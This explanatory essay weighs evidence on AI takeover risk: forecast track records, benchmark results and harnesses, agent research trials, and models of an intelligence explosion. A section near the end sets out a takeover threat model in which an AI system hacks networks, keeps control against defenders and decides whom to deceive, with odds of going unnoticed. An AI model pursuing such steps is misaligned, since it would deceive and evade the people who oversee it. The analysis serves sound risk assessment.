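### How *AI 2027*'s predictions have turned out

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* made dated predictions, and in February 2026 the group graded those for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on numerical measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

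| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5 percent |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The authors estimate a lead of 0 to 2 months |

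The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop these from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent. The authors also graded their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet so that others could check the results.

At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, which would shift the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

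In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent in his own forecast. The increase does not prove that AI progress had sped up, because the team had also stopped counting the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. The team also acknowledged new mistakes. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story predicted for mid-2026, and the team's biggest error was its prediction about public interest in AI, at least on the survey measure it had chosen.

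This is a respectable record for such specific predictions, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will take over. The graded predictions concern revenue, computing power, test scores and how people use AI, not whether a superintelligence would oppose people or could defeat them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the grading observed that no one can grade claims about AI systems' goals until something goes seriously wrong.

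Early predictions that came true are evidence of a coming takeover only if they were more likely to come true in a world heading for one. Someone who expects people to stay in control could also have predicted that OpenAI would earn $20 billion. A reader might give takeover a 10 percent chance and think the early predictions were 1.5 times as likely to come true if takeover is coming as if it isn't. Seeing them come true should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 14 percent.

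Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was also right about some things and wrong about others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it but notes that AI-generated propaganda did not increase as he had predicted. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. The export restrictions came in late 2022, and AI won at Diplomacy that same year.

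### The timeline model and its changing dates

The dates in *AI 2027*'s supplements came partly from a mathematical model, which titotal criticised at length in June 2025. The model extended measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that AI can complete at a stated success rate. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in just over four years, whether the starting time horizon is one second or one hour.

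titotal argued that there was little evidence for a curve of this shape, and that a graph the team had shared did not match its own model. The authors corrected the graph and have since acknowledged the error in public. It affects the grading considerably. METR's measurements are at 104 percent of the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from the model, but only 66 percent of the pace of the trajectory on the original graph.

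By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had largely accepted the criticism about the shape of the curve. It wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen, and small differences in that assumption can produce vastly different dates. It now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. For this method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programming twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that companies would have an automated coder when programming was 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

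The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound, a speedup of 1.04 times, comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. If his other two estimates are unchanged, the same calculation gives spring 2030 with that value and autumn 2027 with the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three methods produced similar dates, but he chose the inputs for all of them, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

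His median forecast has moved both later and earlier. It roughly matched the story's timeline when the team began writing, moved to late 2029 by the start of 2026, returned to mid-2028 in April and became slightly earlier in August. As of February, Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s. FutureSearch, which had contributed to the original timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, according to Longterm Wiki. Forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence changes, but a ministry that followed each revision would have rewritten its plans several times in 16 months.

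Since August, the project's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This makes the dates clearer but harder to score. If governments or companies slow development and the automated coder arrives in 2031, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

### Errors in both directions

Other forecasters have also expected too much of AI. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also marks as false a forecast that gave a 60 percent chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. The second forecast is weaker evidence of poor judgement, because an event with a 60 percent chance should fail to happen four times in ten.

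Some influential forecasts have been much too cautious. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the world by comparing the available computing power with that of the human brain. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction made her estimated date too late.

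Forecasters in a single survey can overestimate some kinds of AI progress and underestimate others. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cautions against broadly revising one's views just because the group overestimated benchmark scores. It adds that people can agree about future test scores but disagree about what those scores imply for AGI.

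In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040.

The institute has also scored the short-run questions from its 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, and their accuracy showed no clear connection with their estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters', because superforecasters usually predict events better than subject experts do. But the short-run results give officials little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent or the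 experts' estimate of 3 percent. Sarma and colleagues conclude more generally that too few AGI forecasts can be checked yet to show whose probabilities are reliable.

### Why agreement among language models is weak evidence

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the middle 90 percent of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

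The models behind these 241 estimates learned from much of the same writing, which probably included expert surveys and well-known estimates, and developers then trained them to answer in similar ways. The estimates are therefore not independent, and the standard error calculated as if they were, about 0.3 percentage points (4.6 ÷ √241), is too small. In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Their agreement mainly shows how consistently they reproduce a familiar figure.

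Kauk draws the same conclusion but notes a pattern that simple repetition does not obviously explain. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. The higher estimates may reflect some information these models have about their own capabilities, or the models may have learned more of what people have written about AI risk. Researchers could test this by training models on data that excludes published estimates and giving them the same question.

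## Whether success on narrow tasks shows that general intelligence is near

Most evidence about AI progress comes from tests on specific tasks. A system does well at law exams, then at fixing bugs in real software, then at research mathematics, and people infer that AGI, a system able to do nearly any mental work, must be close. Takeover scenarios that depend on AGI need an inference like this, because nobody can test a system on everything.

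Success on one task is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. An employer can learn a good deal about a school-leaver from a mathematics result, because people who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any school-leaver but can do almost nothing else. Current AI systems are far more general than a calculator, but their abilities are more uneven than a person's.

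### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) disputes the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of counting any improvement, however small, as progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

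Commentators hailed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as the first step of an AI revolution, but its methods contributed little to later language models. Mitchell thought the main obstacle to general intelligence was machines' lack of common sense, which includes infants' basic knowledge of objects, time and other people, and the ability to use that knowledge in new situations.

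Her objection doesn't rule out that a particular advance is a step toward general intelligence. One test is whether the same system, without a redesign, also improves at tasks its developers did not prepare it for. Deep Blue failed that test completely. Language models pass it at least in part, because a single model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem. The disagreement is now mostly about how far their abilities extend beyond what they were trained on.

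Mitchell also warned that researchers name tests after the skill they hope to measure. By 2021, machines had beaten the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and news outlets ran headlines saying that AI understood language better than people. The test covered only a small part of what people mean by understanding, and systems could use shortcuts on many tests of this kind. For example, if the right answer in a reading test were usually the longest one, a system could score well without using the passage.

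### Two rapid rises

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision cannot explain most of the rise.

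Mathematics suits AI because, as Marcus accepted, a program can check the answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether ability transfers. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released this set of small puzzle games in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that a player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but must work out the goal without instructions. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. The designers also tried up to a million random moves in each game to check that nobody could pass the opening level by luck.

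People had solved every game, but no leading AI model scored even 1 percent at launch. That comparison somewhat overstated the difference. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score is based on the square of the ratio between the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players and the number the system takes. A system that finished every level but took twice as many actions as that player would score only 25 percent. Most people would not score 100 percent either, and OpenAI later estimated that the human testers averaged 48 percent on the public games.

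ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. With settings designed by OpenAI, on 96 percent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The foundation had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used these notes to plan several moves ahead.

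The result is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data, but it doesn't show that AGI has arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the organization's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

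### The same model can have several scores

To test a model, researchers need a harness, which is software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much the harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

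| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaderboard set | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public set | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public set | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Leaderboard set | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Leaderboard set | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Leaderboard set | OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and says TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. That comparison makes Astra's score look about 13 times as high as Sol's. When both models used the standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times as high, which is still a very large gain for models released in the same year.

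Which of Astra's two scores is more useful depends on the purpose. Researchers who want to compare models from different companies need to test them with the same harness. An official who wants to know what a model could do for a customer or an attacker should look at its best result with general-purpose settings, because people will use those settings. François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts settings that are available to any customer and were not developed for the test, but rejects a harness built to solve it.

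In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built for one game. It scored 97.1 percent on that game but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Most of the ability evidently came from the people who wrote the harness.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on similar tasks. The foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours without being told what they meant, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training. A developer can also have a model generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, perhaps millions of times. The model may then do well on hidden puzzles because it has been trained on very similar ones.

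Claude Opus 5 may be an example. It scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Anthropic had not seen. On one game with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The ARC Prize Foundation attributed the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

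SWE-bench Verified, the coding test behind one of *AI 2027*'s predictions, had some faults that raised scores and others that lowered them. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had checks that rejected correct solutions.

Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because the best systems score close to the maximum. They recommend tests with new questions every month and hidden questions kept under strict control. But even a new, hidden test covers only one kind of task, and a single score for general ability can hide differences between tasks. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranks first overall on Epoch AI's combined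 index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but is behind by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

### Reliability over many steps

A system can do well on short tasks and still fail at long ones. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each depending on the last, and a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time. The system would look almost perfect on a test of single steps, but if it cannot repair mistakes, its chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

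If the system can check its work and repair nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a system suddenly useful for long jobs, even if its scores on short tasks hardly change. Sceptics can use this arithmetic to explain why impressive models disappoint in practice, but by the same arithmetic, that could change quickly.

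It also explains why the success rate behind a time horizon matters so much. METR publishes horizons for 50 and 80 percent success. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work and has a 50 percent horizon of ten hours. Its 80 percent horizon would be only 3.2 hours, and its 99 percent horizon about nine minutes. Real systems need not follow this pattern exactly, but a 50 percent horizon of ten hours does not mean that a firm can leave a system alone for a working day. A programmer who can test the result and try again might accept a 50 percent success rate, but a hospital could not accept it for prescriptions.

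METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measure is therefore now least informative for the strongest systems, which matter most to a takeover scenario. A long horizon on well-specified software tasks also does not show whether a system can decide which task is worth doing.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data has changed, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and internet access, but could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. Each paper's original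 authors then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

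Even so, the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on those ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few methods without success, then argued that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

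The agents were therefore good at repairing mistakes that produce an error message, such as those that crash a program, because they could try changes until the message went away. They were bad at repairing mistakes like a poor choice of research question, which produces no such message. The earlier calculation about repaired errors applies well to the first kind of mistake but much less to the second.

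Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions. The agents also had to submit something, so they could not report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are among the authors. The team published the reviews so that others could check its judgement. When it repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the problems recurred.

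A more serious limitation is that the team did not test Astra or Opus 5, and could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in advanced AI research the company had deliberately limited. The results are good evidence that the tested systems lacked good research judgement despite high scores on research engineering, but weak evidence about how long that gap will last. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in about six months, and nobody has shown that research judgement is harder to improve.

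### Doubts about current methods

Some researchers think that better scores will never lead to AGI unless the underlying methods change. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

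Their answers depend on what they counted as a current approach. Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. They then began to train models to reason at length before answering. Models not trained this way still did poorly on the first ARC test in March 2026, more than six years after its release, while Opus 5 has scored 97.5 percent. Respondents who thought that size alone would not be enough were right about that test. But the first reasoning models appeared before the report, so doubts about the older method were not a good way to predict how soon a better one would arrive.

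LeCun still held in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mostly from text, whereas an intelligent system needs an internal model of the physical world to predict the results of its actions and plan. He has also argued that a language model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, so small errors accumulate, much as in the example with 100 steps.

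Later results have weakened the argument about accumulating errors, because reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back. Astra's notes on the ARC games also suggest that a language model can build a usable model of an unfamiliar world. However, those worlds were flat grids in which nothing happened until the player moved, so the games provide little evidence about whether a robot could cook in a stranger's kitchen. LeCun's position has therefore held up better for physical work than for planning in general.

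In 2021, Mitchell listed holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the everyday things that are hardest for machines. Chatbots now converse fluently, but her point that a test can measure much less than its name suggests still holds, as the results on Witness illustrate.

Klainerman raises a newer objection that high scores in mathematics do not answer. Training improves a system against a goal that people supply, such as a correct proof, and he asks what goal anyone could have set that would have led to calculus. He contrasts Abel and Galois, two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree, and Galois explained why with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. In Klainerman's view, AI's results so far do not show that it could do what Galois did. Jacob Tsimerman,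 who won the Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. Mathematicians could test these views by seeing whether their colleagues adopt concepts that AI invents, though this will take longer than checking a proof.

### Whether a takeover needs general ability

All these doubts concern general intelligence, and an AI system might be able to take over without it. A system that was excellent at AI research and at breaking into computers could be very dangerous even if it wrote poor novels and could not fold laundry. On this view, sceptics who point to the many things AI cannot do are not addressing whether it could take over.

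Recent progress gives this reply some support. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current systems can automate work in fields where they have enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Hacking often meets both conditions, because an attack either gets into a computer or fails. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI also rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" in its own safety framework. Uneven progress is not reassuring if AI improves fastest at the things that make it dangerous.

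AI research is a harder case because only part of it is easy to check. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where a program can measure the result. The two rejected papers suggest that agents were much worse at choosing what to investigate. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the leading companies' progress depends on such choices rather than on improving measurable results. If improving measurable results is enough, the failures in their study would hardly slow an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* assumes something similar, since Agent-2 speeds up OpenBrain's research despite its weak judgement about experiments.

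However, a takeover requires more than breaking in. The system would have to keep control while people changed passwords, disconnected cables and cut the power. It would also need people or robots to maintain its computers, and would have to judge when to act and whom to deceive. Success at these tasks can't be checked automatically, and the system could not practise them against a real government without revealing itself. MIRI argues that people get only one attempt at building a superintelligence safely, but a system might also get only one attempt at a takeover. If its plan needed 100 steps and each had a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed, people would have about a 63 percent chance of noticing something. That would help only if they noticed while they could still stop the system.

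The reply is therefore more convincing about a disaster than about lasting control. A system with a few exceptional abilities might shut down hospitals or power stations, but would probably need broader competence to govern afterwards. A government that waited for agreement that AGI had arrived could miss both dangers. It would learn more by testing whether a system can break into a well-defended network, stay there after the defenders respond, and improve its successor without help.

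## Whether a takeover could happen suddenly

For a sudden takeover to happen, AI systems would have to become much more capable before governments could respond, then quickly use their abilities to gain lasting control. Researchers know more about the first step, because they can study how fast AI has improved and how much it already contributes to its own development. No AI system has taken lasting control of a country, so claims about the second step rest on reasoning and on incidents involving weaker systems.

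### How AI could speed up its own development

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with an example. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough improvements to make AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two copies of the system. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes three, the two copies finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

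Eth and Davidson measure this with a number called r, which is how many times AI software doubles in capability each time the total research done on it so far doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data.

For each doubling of software, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research, the workforce also doubles with each software doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months, that the number of chips stays the same, and that AI researchers do not get in one another's way.

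| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 12 months | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. That cannot happen, because r would fall as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

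A government should care about the length of the first doubling as well as about r. Forethought estimates that AI software has been doubling about every six months, and guesses that a workforce of millions of AI researchers could cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as capable in about ten months, even though progress would be slowing down. If the first doubling took 12 months and r were 1.5, progress would speed up, but the same five doublings would take about 40 months.

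Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI compared gains in the efficiency of image recognition with growth in the number of researchers, and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one type of logic problem. Researchers in all these fields were also getting more computing power, which may have produced some of the progress. Forethought allowed for this, and its best guess is that r would be between about 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stopped growing. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take about 30 percent less time.

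Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models. A company could produce better evidence by giving some research teams more staff and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider this expensive and suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

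### Limits from computing power and experiments

Field and colleagues' interviewees most often gave limited computing power as their reason for doubting explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If thinking and programming took 30 percent of a research project's time and waiting for experiments took 70 percent, AI that made the thinking and programming 100 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.003)).

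Forethought gives several reasons to think that companies could get round this limit. More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and find faults before running them. If they needed only half as many experiments, the project in the example would go about 2.8 times as fast.

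Some improvements may work only at large scale. In one analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A method that helps only very large models is useless to a company without the chips to train one. If most new methods are like this, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress, however good its AI researchers were.

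Training a leading model also takes months, and the model cannot help build its successor until training ends. Forethought replies that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, a company could cut a two-month training run to about three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more powerful. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

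AI researchers might also duplicate one another's work. If twice as many researchers produced only 1.4 times as many useful results, and the estimate of r did not already allow for this, progress would not accelerate even at r = 1.5. Each doubling would take about 13 percent longer than the last, rather than 21 percent less time.

More chips would ease most of these limits, and revenue from better AI could pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a fuller version of their model but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. The effect also depends on people outside the AI companies. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects.

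### Whether AI progress is already accelerating

AI companies report that their researchers use AI far more than a year ago. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI programming had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart posted by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher spending roughly $600 a day on AI agents by late August, up from almost nothing in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

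None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. A researcher can spend $600 on experiments that fail, and a long program is not necessarily better than a short one. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), arguing that results on OpenAI's real research tasks have been flat.

In a more direct measure, Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

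These two results are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 percent, so research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). On the same assumptions, research would go twice as fast if Claude did half the work and 20 times as fast if it did 95 percent. The rapid growth in Claude's share is therefore more worrying than its present effect on speed, though the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

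Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with Epoch AI's combined index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Past data suggest that making AI training 1 percent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes training 1 percent more efficient, because both had been growing about threefold a year. Progress would therefore keep accelerating only if each 0.065-point gain raised research effort by more than 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point (1 ÷ 0.065).

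The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. At 15 percent per point, their productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

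Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they could easily be wrong to conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. The 9 percent figure is an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that training efficiency triples every year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent with their other assumptions unchanged. The threshold would be higher, however, if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests.

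In comments published in a METR research note (2026), two of the paper's authors say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They add that differing definitions of self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion, which may also have affected the Cybernews poll.

Forecasters take rapid acceleration seriously but think it unlikely. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and better software combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. AI Impacts' respondents were similarly cautious about specific dates.

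A September 2026 paper has more than 20 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The involvement of senior people at two competing companies matters because they can see unpublished results. But a system could complete a long project without speeding up the arrival of the next generation of AI, for instance if it spent most of the project waiting for chips.

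### Acceleration in only some fields

AI could improve very quickly at AI research while improving slowly at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in all areas. They expect the rapid improvement to be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as programming, games and mathematics.

Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. If the programs that run on AI chips already use half of the chips' capacity, AI can make them at most twice as fast. After that, progress depends on parts of the work that AI may be worse at. Suppose a training run spends ten hours on calculations that AI can speed up and ten on others that it can't. Making the first part 1,000 times faster cuts the total from 20 hours to just over ten, and speeding up that part further will help little.

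In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further and denies that automated AI research would quickly produce a general superintelligence. He argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only such source is slow, difficult contact with the real world. An AI system in a data centre could practise programming all day, but it could not learn to run a hospital without working in one. If he is right, companies would have to use AI throughout the economy before it became superintelligent, and governments would have warning.

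Reed's argument is stronger for hospitals than for computer security, where a company can create as many practice networks as it likes. A narrow acceleration could therefore make AI systems excellent at hacking before they were competent at management. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a system working on narrow goals might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, in which case learning hospital work would require much less practice.

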